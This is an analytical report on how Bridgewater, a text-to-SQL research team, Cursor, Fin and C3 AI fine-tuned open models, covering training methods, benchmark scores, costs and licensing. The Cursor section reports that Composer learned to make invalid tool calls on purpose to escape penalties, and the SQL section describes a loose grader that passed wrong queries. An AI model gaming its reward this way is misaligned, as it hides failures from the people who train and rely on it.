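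The gain may also have less to do with investing than the article implies. Removing interleaved batches from the recipe lowers accuracy on all six tasks by more than 12 points, but lowers F1 on the three relevance tasks by only 4 points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the improvement came from learning where boilerplate begins, which is closer to learning a house convention than an investor's judgment.

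OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the test, and neither Bridgewater nor Thinking Machines appears to have run the six tasks on newer ones. The October review of Tinker lists financial judgment among its customers' successes but gives no new figures. In November, 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reported a related test by Thinking Machines on investment analysis, using public earnings calls. The company's new model, Inkling 2 Small, needed 75 training steps to match its predecessor's result after 200. That shows better starting models make fine-tuning quicker, but it doesn't measure the gap to frontier models.

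*A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from Noeri, a company that specialises open models for customers, offers a more recent comparison. On PRBench, a test of finance and law questions, Noeri's version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 66.0% at 13 cents per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% at 52 cents, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 40.2% at 6 cents. A specialised open model could therefore still lead in late November. But these are the company's own numbers for its own product. Noeri had also improved the software around the model, and it compared the model with those it says most teams use, which are not the strongest.

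### A second test, on database queries

In August 2026 a team mostly from the University of Illinois, including one AIA Labs researcher, applied the approach to a task with checkable answers, turning plain questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* presents the results, and the technical paper is Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*.

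The team drew 2,500 examples from the training part of BIRD, a public collection of questions paired with reference queries. Experts found at least one error in 61.1% of them, and 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong. One question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query selected tweets with more than 10.

Unlike Bridgewater in June, the team had experts examine every example, in two to four rounds. OpenAI's o3 also reviewed the data. Its error flags were right 90.6% of the time, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors. If the experts had looked only at flagged examples, they would have missed about three quarters of the errors. Bridgewater flagged documents by a different method, so this miss rate doesn't directly apply there.

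Another of the team's results is more relevant to the June scheme. Many queries must remove duplicates before counting, and a model trained on the uncorrected data did this correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. The model had learned the annotators' mistake, so checking where it disagreed with its labels would have missed many of these errors.

The best evidence for expert correction is a comparison in which only the training data differed. The team trained Qwen3-235B once on the original BIRD examples and once on the corrected ones. The model trained on the corrected examples scored 16, 12 and 14 points higher on three tests, two of which came from a different collection.

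The team then trained Kimi K2.6, a stronger open model from Moonshot, with a rank-32 LoRA add-on. Trained on clean data, it scored 88.55%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, which scored in the mid-80s. To raise the score further, the researchers had to fix the grader, which accepted any query that returned the right result on the sample database. In a trial run, 32.8% of the accepted queries were not equivalent to the reference query. One averaged the prices of individual items instead of the spending per order, and passed because every order in the sample contained a single item. The team added a program that checks whether a query is equivalent to the reference, and reduced the reward when it wasn't.

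The model also failed to use information it was given. For example, it was given a definition of "sodium-free" as zero sodium but searched for recipes with less than 5. Such errors accounted for 8 of 33 failures in a small analysis. The team then required the model to turn each supplied fact into a condition and check its query against those conditions. After this change, such errors accounted for 1 of 23 failures.

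The final model scored 91.37% at 3.5 cents per question. When it answered each question 16 times and took the most common result, it scored 92.97% at 56 cents, 12 to 15% of what the two frontier models cost. Human experts had scored 92.96%, but on a different set of BIRD questions. The model's test had about 500 questions, so each answer is worth 0.2 points, and the scores show only that the model is at about human level.

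The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) concludes that checking data carefully may now improve results more than building more elaborate software around the model. Still, the test provides little evidence for or against the idea of tacit judgment, because experts can explain why a query is wrong. The team also published its corrected data and code, so any company can get the same improvement.

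### Who gained

Bridgewater got a filter that makes fewer mistakes and costs less to run. Bridgewater has published the recipe, and any competitor can use Qwen and Tinker, so the labels are the only part of the project they can't obtain. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* lists expert feedback, a historical economic database and a written body of reasoning about markets among the assets Bridgewater believes are irreplaceable. Bridgewater can reuse its labels on the next open model, as Harvey can its marking schemes, so its advantage is more durable than BloombergGPT's.

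This advantage is limited partly because other funds can have their own investors label documents. Good automatic filtering may become common across the industry, even if each fund's filter reflects its investors' taste. Bridgewater's experts will also have to keep labelling, because what counts as relevant changes with the markets. A better filter saves reading time, but Bridgewater hasn't shown that it improves investment returns.

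Thinking Machines gained a paying customer and a success to advertise, but not the labels. Its service also faces competition. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face among the companies that help customers use or adapt models. Training expertise is also becoming less scarce. In a demonstration that 智东西 describes, Inkling 2 Small wrote its own tests, prepared data, compared recipes and fine-tuned a small Qwen model in just over four hours for $426.

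Alibaba supplied the most expensive part, a pretrained model, and let others use it without charge. In return it got wider use and the body of research that led Bridgewater to choose Qwen. That does little to keep customers, as the database team showed by switching to a Moonshot model within two months. Thinking Machines has also become a rival supplier, releasing its own open-weight model in July 2026, described in Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the release as a bet that companies care more about making a model their own than about having the smartest one.

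## Cursor: a coding model built on a Chinese open model

Cursor, which SpaceX owned by August 2026, is a code editor in which a programmer describes a change and an AI agent makes it by reading files, editing them and running commands. For most of its history the agent relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2025 Cursor released its own coding model, Composer 1. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, found no way to use it outside Cursor. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, which its engineers built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

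Unlike Bridgewater's six tasks, the steps of a coding job depend on one another, and an agent may use its tools hundreds of times on one job. If a job had 200 steps and every step had to succeed, an agent with a 99% success rate per step would finish about 13% of jobs, and one with a 99.9% rate would finish about 82%. Real agents do better than this because they can run tests and correct themselves, but a coding model still has to be good at nearly everything the job involves.

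### Suppliers that compete with their customer

Anthropic and OpenAI sell tokens to Cursor, but they also compete with it for programmers through their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They can sell subscriptions at prices that Cursor can't match without losing money. For example, if a programmer pays Cursor $20 a month and uses tokens that cost $24 at API prices but only $10 for the lab to produce, Cursor loses $4 on that customer and the lab earns $14. If the lab sells the same subscription itself, it earns $10.

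Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, seems to have been about minus 20% on annualised revenue of about $4 billion, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Tunguz, an investor, described the problem in terms of three layers: computing power, models and a way to reach customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all three, while Cursor had only the last.

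A company in this position can raise its prices, limit use or replace some of the tokens it buys. Cursor took the third option with Composer. If Cursor could serve the customer in the example for $8 with its own model, a $4 loss would become a $12 gain, before the cost of training. Sacra made its estimate after several versions of Composer had come out, so the model had evidently not yet fixed the margin. Cursor hasn't published how much of its customers' work Composer does or what the training cost.

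### From Kimi K2.5 to a coding model

According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor tested candidate base models on their knowledge of coding, their ability to keep track of a changing state and how well they predicted Cursor's own private code. It also considered how fast and cheaply each would run. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, so it costs far less to run than its size suggests.

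The prediction test needs a definition, because the team's main finding depends on it. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e^L, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

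Cursor then continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large mix of data, mostly code. Most of the computation was spent on 32,000-token passages. A shorter phase used 256,000-token passages to prepare the model for large codebases. The stage ended with a brief round of supervised training on coding tasks. The model's loss on Cursor's private code fell steadily throughout.

A lower loss on raw code doesn't guarantee a better agent, as Yang and colleagues' poor result from training on raw articles suggests. Cursor therefore tested the link in a smaller experiment with Qwen3-Coder, an open coding model with 30 billion parameters. It gave copies of the model small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same short supervised training and the same reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

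This is useful to a company with a limited budget, because measuring loss costs much less than reinforcement learning. But the experiment compared only three amounts of pretraining, on one model much smaller than Kimi K2.5. It also measured rewards after a fixed number of steps, and a copy that started behind might catch up with longer training. Cursor hasn't published a version of Composer 2 without continued pretraining, so it is unknown how much of the final gain came from this stage.

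### Reinforcement learning inside the product

For the second stage, Cursor trained the model in a reproduction of its own product to minimize the differences between training and real use. Each attempt ran in a separate virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. The model had the same tools as in the editor, such as file search, a terminal and web search, and Cursor ran a private copy of its servers to support them. Unlike Kimi K2.5, this training environment isn't available for rivals to download.

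The model tried each task several times, and training favoured attempts whose code was more correct, shorter and closer to good engineering practice. Cursor updated every weight, whereas Harvey trained only a small LoRA add-on to its base model. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, ran the model while it made its attempts, and Cursor sent Fireworks new weights after each training step.

Cursor's team changed the GRPO method that Bridgewater had also started from. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's distance from the group's average score by the spread of the scores. If four attempts are all correct, but three score 1.00 and the fourth scores 0.98 because its code is a little clumsy, the fourth gets a weight of −1.73. In a group with two right answers scored 1 and two wrong ones scored 0, each wrong answer gets only −1. Cursor left out the division because it would penalize slight clumsiness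 more than failure.

The team also wanted quick answers to easy requests and patience with difficult ones. It subtracted a penalty for effort,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty for a little more effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as x grows. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for instance, an extra step costs ten times as much at the start of a job as it does at x = 99. One result was that the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

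Cursor added some of the other rewards to correct unwanted behaviour it saw during training. The model had begun to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal. When the record of a long job outgrows what the model can read at once, Composer writes a summary and continues from that. Training gave the summaries the same final reward as the rest of the attempt, so summaries that lost important details scored badly.

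During Cursor's reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score across several attempts both rose. This suggests that the model learned to solve tasks it could not solve before. If the training had mostly made it choose its known good answers more often, as critics of reinforcement learning argue, only the average should have risen.

### Training on live use

Simulated tasks leave out the user, who gives vague instructions, changes their mind and undoes work they dislike, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions. According to *Composer*, Cursor's product page for the model, the company deploys a version, turns users' interactions into rewards and releases an improved version several times a day.

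A code editor is a good place to collect such rewards. A lab that sells tokens sees what its model wrote, but the editor's maker also sees whether the programmer kept the code, rewrote it or complained in the next message. These signals are plentiful and require no paid experts, but they are crude, because a programmer may keep code that has a hidden bug or reject good code after a change of plan.

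The model can also learn to exploit the way rewards are collected. According to Cursor's article on the method, the company at first discarded sessions in which the model had made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results. Training on live use therefore needs constant supervision, since a fault in the scoring reaches customers within hours.

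Cursor's customers produce training signals as they work, whereas Bridgewater had to pay its own investors to correct labels. But Cursor gets these signals only while customers keep using Composer, and Anthropic and OpenAI get a similar view of what programmers do through Claude Code and Codex.

### Scores and prices

Cursor uses three main tests. In SWE-bench Multilingual, a model has to fix reported faults in public software projects, and in Terminal-Bench, it has to complete tasks through a command line. CursorBench is Cursor's own private test. For other companies' models, the table uses the developer's own scores on the public tests where they were published. Scores are percentages of tasks completed, and prices are in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

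| Compared in | Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 0.50 / 2.50 |
| March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (base model) | 36.0 | 73.0 | 50.8 | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 5 / 25 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 75.1 | 2.50 / 15 |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 | 0.50 / 2.50 |
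| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8 | 80.5 | 69.4 | 5 / 25 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 64.3 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 5 / 30 |

The CursorBench scores for March and May aren't comparable, because Cursor made the test harder in between. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the old version and 52.2 on the new one, 11 points below Composer 2.5. The May figures for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are for their highest-effort settings. At their default settings they scored 61.6 and 59.2, below Composer 2.5.

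Composer never came first on either public test, SWE-bench Multilingual or Terminal-Bench. In March, Composer 2 trailed both frontier models on each test. In May, Composer 2.5 almost matched Opus 4.7 on both tests and beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but it trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 13 points on Terminal-Bench. Cursor argues that the model comes close to the frontier models at about a tenth of Opus's price per token.

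Composer 2's gain over its base model, Kimi K2.5, depends heavily on who tested the base model. Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 with Cursor's own software and got 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 8.6 points below Composer 2. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the same model, which leaves a gain of less than a point. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was 14.4 points by Cursor's measurement and 10.9 by Moonshot's. On CursorBench, it was 25.3 points. Training inside one product helped most in that product, though some of the apparent improvement probably arose because Composer had been trained with Cursor's tools and Kimi K2.5 had not.

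Cursor has good reasons to keep its own test, CursorBench. Public test problems leak into training data and are tidier than real work. The typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two common versions of SWE-bench, and its description is much shorter than theirs. In one task, a programmer complains that a job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to work out from the code and server logs, some of them misleading, that a build tool introduced the fault.

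But Cursor chose CursorBench's tasks from its own engineers' sessions, and it trained Composer for the same software in which it runs the test. Outsiders can't check the tasks or the scoring. CursorBench is therefore reasonable evidence that Composer suits Cursor's customers, but weak evidence of how well it codes in general.

Price per token is also an imperfect guide to cost, because one model may use many more tokens than another on the same job. In a comment that Cursor reproduces on its product page, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and put its cost at 10 to 60 times less than that of the higher-effort versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that ranked above it, which supports the claim of a large saving. Cursor also sells a faster version of Composer 2.5 at $3 and $15, only 40% below the price of Opus.

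### The missing credit

Cursor announced Composer 2 in March without naming the model it was built on. Within hours, a developer examining Cursor's API found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Kimi K2.5 and reinforcement learning. Cursor then confirmed the origin, and Aman Sanger, one of its founders, acknowledged that the company should have named Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

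The omission mattered legally because Moonshot had added a condition to the permissive MIT licence that covers Kimi K2.5. Any commercial product that uses the model, or a model derived from it, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Tunguz put Cursor's annualised revenue at $2 billion in April, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold.

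On its own, the clause would have required Cursor to show the name in its editor, not just mention it in a blog post. But a company can agree separate terms with a licensor, and Moonshot's statement implies that some agreement existed. The companies haven't published it, so outsiders can't tell whether it waived the clause. Moonshot did not publicly pursue a breach.

Cursor defended itself partly by citing how much computation it had added. Lee Robinson, who works at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. For Composer 2.5, built on the same version of Kimi, Cursor says that 85% went into its own training, which is more than five times Moonshot's share. But computation is a poor measure of who contributed what. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of it to generate attempts, and those attempts are useful for training only if the model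 is already good enough to succeed at some of them.

The technical report, published within days, named Kimi K2.5 and compared its scores with Composer's. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of the report, Rush thanked the Kimi team and Fireworks. Disclosing the base model doesn't seem to have hurt Cursor, since it released Composer 2.5 two months later and named Kimi as the base.

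### From Cursor to Grok Build

Even with Composer, Cursor still needed computing power. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, announced a partnership with Cursor. According to Quartz (2026), SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for joint work. It chose to buy, and completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor said it sold because access to SpaceX's GPUs would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run.

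Cursor and SpaceX's AI division began training a much larger model together, from scratch instead of on top of Kimi, with ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. In July they released Grok 4.5. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) quotes Cursor calling it the first model the company had built for more than software engineering. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded the removal of Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 on the day of the release.

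Composer 2.5 is still Cursor's cheap option. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, while Grok 4.5's prices start at $2 and $6, and Cursor still recommends it for everyday coding. But more than six months after its release, it remains the newest Composer on Cursor's site, and the frontier models it nearly matched in May now have newer versions.

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, and the old site now displays "Cursor is now Grok Build". The business has kept growing. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on SpaceX's filings, gives Cursor's revenue as $608 million for the 48 days between the closing of the deal and the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

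The purchase also led to a supply problem that a company with its own model might hope to avoid. Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and withhold future models. Its stated reasons were that Musk's companies had broken earlier agreements and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since programmers who wanted its models might move to Codex.

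OpenAI let the November date pass without cutting access and on 2 December announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family and adds limits on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The limits are presumably meant to prevent distillation, since SpaceX trains its own models and could train them on OpenAI's outputs.

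### Whether Composer kept Cursor independent

The sale wasn't a rescue, because Cursor had other sources of money. Quartz reports that it was raising $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion when SpaceX made its offer. Its valuation had been $29.3 billion the previous November. Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* reports that a shortage of computing power held back Cursor's growth, and quotes an analyst who thought its models were impressive for their cost.

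Composer may therefore have raised the price that Cursor's owners received, but its effect is hard to separate from the value of Cursor's customers. Sacra thinks xAI also wanted Cursor's record of programmers' edits to train a competitive coding model. On that view, the most valuable asset was the product that generated the data, and Composer was one example of what could be done with it.

A narrow model made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI for routine work, but customers still wanted the strongest models for difficult jobs. Cursor also depended on Moonshot for a base model and on outside capital for the computing power it would need to train its own. Moonshot could not withdraw the Kimi weights that Cursor already had, but its next model might not be as good or as freely available.

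Joining SpaceX solved the shortage but created a new conflict of interest. Ehsan (2026) notes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. Cursor staff admitted in a user forum thread, *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, that a bug had caused a promotion for Grok 4.5 to override users' chosen models. Cursor withdrew the promotion, but the conflict of interest gives customers reason to doubt Cursor, as Cursor once had reason to doubt the labs.

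Other suppliers stayed with Cursor. The market research firm IDC (2026) suggested in September that Anthropic kept providing its models because it valued access to SpaceX's computing power more than it feared competition from Cursor and Grok. If that is right, Cursor's access to Claude now depends on Anthropic's need for the data centres of Cursor's owner, and very little on Composer.

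## Fin and C3 AI: software vendors with models for one product

Fin and C3 AI had narrower reasons for training their own models than Cursor, which partly wanted to escape suppliers that compete with it. Fin, which dropped the name Intercom in 2026, sells businesses an AI agent, also called Fin, that answers their customers' questions. The company wanted cheaper and better answers than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave. C3 AI needed a model trained on its own programming system, which public data doesn't contain. Both vendors still use general models for other work.

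### A small model for summaries

At first Fin chose not to train its own models. It had tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on live conversations, but better prompts helped more, and a stronger frontier model came out every few months. Fergal Reid, who runs its AI group, explained the company's change of mind on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026. General models had become intelligent enough to answer questions from a client's help articles, and Fin now cared more about fine control, such as when to hand a customer to a person. Open-weight models had also become good enough to build on.

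Fin began with a supporting task, condensing the customer's messages into one clear question before searching the help articles. GPT-4.1 did this with more than 5,000 tokens of instructions and over 80 examples, many of them to stop it from treating "thanks" or "are you there?" as a question. Reid recalled, without being certain, that this step alone cost about $250,000 a month.

Fin split the job in two. A small classifier now decides whether the messages contain a question, and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 writes the question out. Fin trained a LoRA add-on for Qwen3 on 60,000 anonymised examples. Using Qwen3's summaries, Fin could answer 18.0% of test conversations before this training and 63.4% after it, compared with 63.3% using GPT-4.1. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 55.0%.

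Fin also trained a version only on conversations in which the customer had confirmed that the answer helped. That version scored 36.4%, because the strict selection removed the difficult cases it needed to learn from and it learned to summarise only the clearest questions. Bridgewater, by contrast, had benefited from correcting wrong labels.

In a week-long test on live conversations, the 14-billion-parameter model cut the cost per transaction by 12.5%. The share of conversations answered fell by 0.1 percentage points, and responses took a tenth of a second longer. Reid said the model saved almost all of the $250,000. The two savings figures are consistent if summarising made up about an eighth of a total bill of roughly $2 million a month.

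### Apex 1.0

Apex replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 in the central job of writing the answer. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (26 March 2026) reported that nearly all English chat and email conversations already ran on Apex. According to Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck*, Reid had expected Apex only to be cheaper, but realised during training that it would also be better.

The company built Apex on an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It declined to name the base model, citing competition and a plan to change base models over time. VentureBeat questioned the secrecy. Eoghan McCabe, the chief executive, had argued that pretraining was now a commodity and post-training was the hard part. If so, the name of the base model should be of little use to a rival.

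Fin trained Apex with reinforcement learning. Reid described the company's general method a month before the announcement. A separate model predicts whether a real customer would consider the problem solved, and the reward depends on that prediction, on length and formatting, and on evaluations by other open models. Cursor updates its model from live sessions several times a day, but Reid thought customer service changes from month to month, so Fin could train on past data and test the finished model live.

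Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, according to figures the company gave VentureBeat. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Apex cost about a fifth as much to run as the frontier models and answered in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next fastest model. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that one large gaming client's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight when it switched from Sonnet 4.0. Sonnet 4.0 was an older model, so the seven-point gain overstates Apex's lead over the best alternatives of the time.

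The company also advertises 65% fewer hallucinations, or invented statements. VentureBeat and Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability* both make clear that the comparison is with Sonnet 4.6, the weakest of the three rivals at resolving issues. Fin says that Apex also beat GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 on hallucinations, but the 65% doesn't apply to them. Reid said that his team adds every hallucination a client reports to its test collection. If the 65% came from that collection, it probably favours Apex, since many of the questions would have been included because an earlier Claude model got them wrong.

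### What counts as resolved

Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the last answer helped, or leaves and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge when its last message was a question. A conversation still counts as resolved if the customer gives up in frustration and leaves, unless the agent detects the frustration and hands over to a person.

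Reid said that explicit confirmations are only about 30 to 40% as common as silent exits, so most of Apex's 73.1% probably consists of people who left without confirming. Some clients dislike the assumption that these people's problems were resolved. In an Intercom Community forum thread titled *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, one client asked for a better way to make it. A staff member replied that the company had wrongly told clients at an event that it wouldn't charge for a conversation after one of their employees joined it.

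Fin tests new models with A/B tests, which randomly assign live conversations to the old model or the new one. An agent that frustrates customers into leaving would raise assumed resolutions, where the customer leaves without replying, but not confirmed ones, where the customer says thank you. Reid's team therefore requires confirmed resolutions to hold steady or rise along with the assumed ones.

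The team also found that slower answers get more resolutions, including confirmed ones, perhaps because customers think the agent has worked harder. Apex was faster than its rivals, so this effect should have lowered its resolution rate relative to theirs.

At Fin's scale, a two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100,000 conversations per model and a resolution rate near 72%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points. Detecting the tenth of a point that Reid says he cares about would take about 1.6 million conversations per model, and an earlier test of Claude against GPT involved several million. It is less certain what the two points consist of, because the headline rates combine confirmed resolutions with conversations that customers left without confirming a resolution.

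### What two points are worth

Fin charges $0.99 for each resolved conversation and nothing for a failure, but it pays to run the model either way. Its margin per conversation, before other costs, is

m = p × r − c,

where p is the price of a resolution, r the resolution rate and c the cost of running the model. A higher r adds revenue without adding cost. If Fin sold a fixed monthly subscription instead, a better resolution rate would help it keep clients but wouldn't raise the bill.

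The table applies this to two million conversations a week. The resolution rates and the price come from the company. The 20 cents per conversation for a frontier model is an assumption, and the 4 cents for Apex follows from the claim that it costs a fifth as much.

| Per week | Frontier model | Apex 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Resolution rate | 71.1% | 73.1% |
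| Resolved | 1,422,000 | 1,462,000 |
| Revenue at $0.99 | $1,407,780 | $1,447,380 |
| Cost of the model (assumed) | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Left over | $1,007,780 | $1,367,380 |

The 40,000 extra resolutions bring in $39,600 a week, or about $2.1 million a year, which is 2.8% more revenue from the same conversations. The cheaper model saves $320,000 a week, about eight times as much. The extra resolutions would be worth more than the saving only if a frontier model cost less than about 2.5 cents per conversation. The lower cost therefore probably matters more to Fin's profits than the two-point lead, though the lead is the more impressive claim.

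The example may understate the volume. Fin handles two million conversations a week by some accounts and resolves two million by others. Two million resolutions a week at $0.99 each would bring in $103 million a year, close to the nearly $100 million in recurring revenue that the company reported, so two million is probably the number resolved. The match also suggests that clients pay about the list price on average.

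The extra resolutions are worth more to Fin's clients than to Fin. If we also assume that a person costs a client $5 to handle a conversation, each extra resolution saves the client $4.01 after Fin's fee, or about $160,000 a week in total. Fin keeps the saving on running costs because it did not change its price when it introduced Apex. That price was below cost when Fin launched on GPT-4, but falling costs have since made it profitable.

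Accuracy matters more where the fee is higher. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists a charge of $9.99 for each promising sales lead the agent identifies. Two more leads per hundred conversations would be worth 20 cents per conversation, ten times as much as two more support resolutions.

Competition may give clients more of the gain. Caruana (2026) reports in *Zendesk moves beyond ticket closures with outcome-based AI* that Zendesk, a rival to Fin, also charges only when its AI resolves an issue. A rival with an equally cheap model could undercut Fin's price of $0.99 per resolution.

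### C3 AI's private programming system

Developers using C3 AI's platform write code for its programming system, the Type System. General models passed 11% of C3's coding tests with retrieval alone and about 60% with agents and tools. The agents took roughly two minutes per response, so a developer who made 30 requests a day would spend about an hour waiting.

Retrieval can supply the right page of documentation, but the model still has to use an unfamiliar system correctly many times in a row, and one mistake can break the program. That may be why a model given only the documentation fails so often.

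C3 therefore trains its own model, Narwhal, which writes C3-specific code and helps with documentation, customer support and tools for agents. Lorica credits a small data-science group, which already had the company's code and documentation, feedback from production and internal tests. The group has repeated the process across five generations as better open models appeared. The 11% and 60% figures are for the alternatives to Narwhal, so they don't show how much C3 gained by training it.

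Hardly anyone outside C3's platform needs a model that knows its Type System. C3 benefits from faster development and a product that is easier to use, but how much those are worth depends on the platform's value.

### Whether the next general model closes the gap

Tunguz thought that gains like Apex's might be temporary, because general models keep improving, as they did after BloombergGPT. Reid partly agrees. He told Chain of Thought that returns to more data diminish quickly and that tens of millions of examples provide much of the benefit, which leaves the large labs in a strong position. But he also argued that beyond a certain level of intelligence, a smarter support agent may be no better at customer service, and tuning for the job matters more.

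VentureBeat judged Apex's two-point lead to be larger than the usual gap between successive frontier models, but two or three releases could close it if Apex did not improve.

Fin has since released Apex 2.0, which uses a stronger base model and new training data. Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than with Apex 1.0. The 8.6% is a relative increase in confirmed resolutions only, so it isn't comparable with the earlier two points. If customers had confirmed 20 resolutions in every 100 conversations, they would now confirm about 22. Some of the additional confirmations may come from people who would otherwise have left without confirming, and Fin would have charged for those conversations anyway.

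These figures also don't cover newer frontier models. Apex for Procedures, a separate model for requests that take several steps under a client's rules, gives a better comparison. Fin reports that this model achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, with 37% fewer hallucinations, and that Sonnet 5 was the best frontier model Fin tried on this work. But Sonnet 5 is one of Anthropic's lower-priced models. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported in June that it approached the performance of Opus 4.8, which was less capable than Anthropic's restricted models. So specialised training still gave Fin a lead over a mid-priced model released after Apex 1.0, but it is unclear whether Apex would beat the strongest models of December 2026.

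Fin also has less to lose than a company whose product is the model. Reid estimated that Fin's resolution rate had risen from about 30% at launch to nearly 70%, and that most of the improvement came from the systems around the answering model, especially those that find and rank help articles. If a general model became better and cheaper, Fin could switch to it and keep those systems, much as Harvey kept its software when general models overtook its first model. To displace Apex today, a general model would have to match its cost as well as its accuracy.

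C3's position is different because Narwhal's training doesn't go out of date when a lab releases a new general model, which still won't have been trained on the Type System. But frontier models did much better on C3's tests once they had agents and tools, and general models keep getting better at using them. Narwhal's accuracy advantage could therefore shrink, while its speed would be harder to match because it doesn't have to look up as much.

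### Selling Apex to other companies

When Apex launched, businesses could use it only through Fin's agent. A week later, Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* announced separate access to the model, with contracts starting at $250,000 a year. That equals about 250,000 resolutions at $0.99 each, so the offer suits large companies that want to build their own agents. Intercom also offered to license its models to direct competitors, naming Decagon and Sierra.

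When Intercom sells Apex through an API, the buyer collects the extra revenue from a two-point gain in resolution rate. Intercom charges API customers for usage, so it gets paid whether or not the end customer's problem is solved. A buyer that charges its own clients $0.99 per resolution would earn about two cents more per conversation from the gain. That is roughly the most it should pay for Apex's accuracy, on top of whatever it saves on running costs. Intercom gives up part of the gain in return for steadier revenue and volume it might not have won itself.

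By licensing Apex, Fin also gives up part of its lead. A competitor that licenses the model can match the answers of Fin's own agent, so Fin has to compete on its search systems, ease of use and price. Fin trains its models on de-identified conversations from its own agent, excluding those of some clients, such as clients with workspaces hosted in the EU or Australia. When another company runs the agent, that company sees whether the customer came back, and Fin may lose the feedback it needs for the next version. A buyer could also train a replacement on Apex's answers, unless the contract prevents it.

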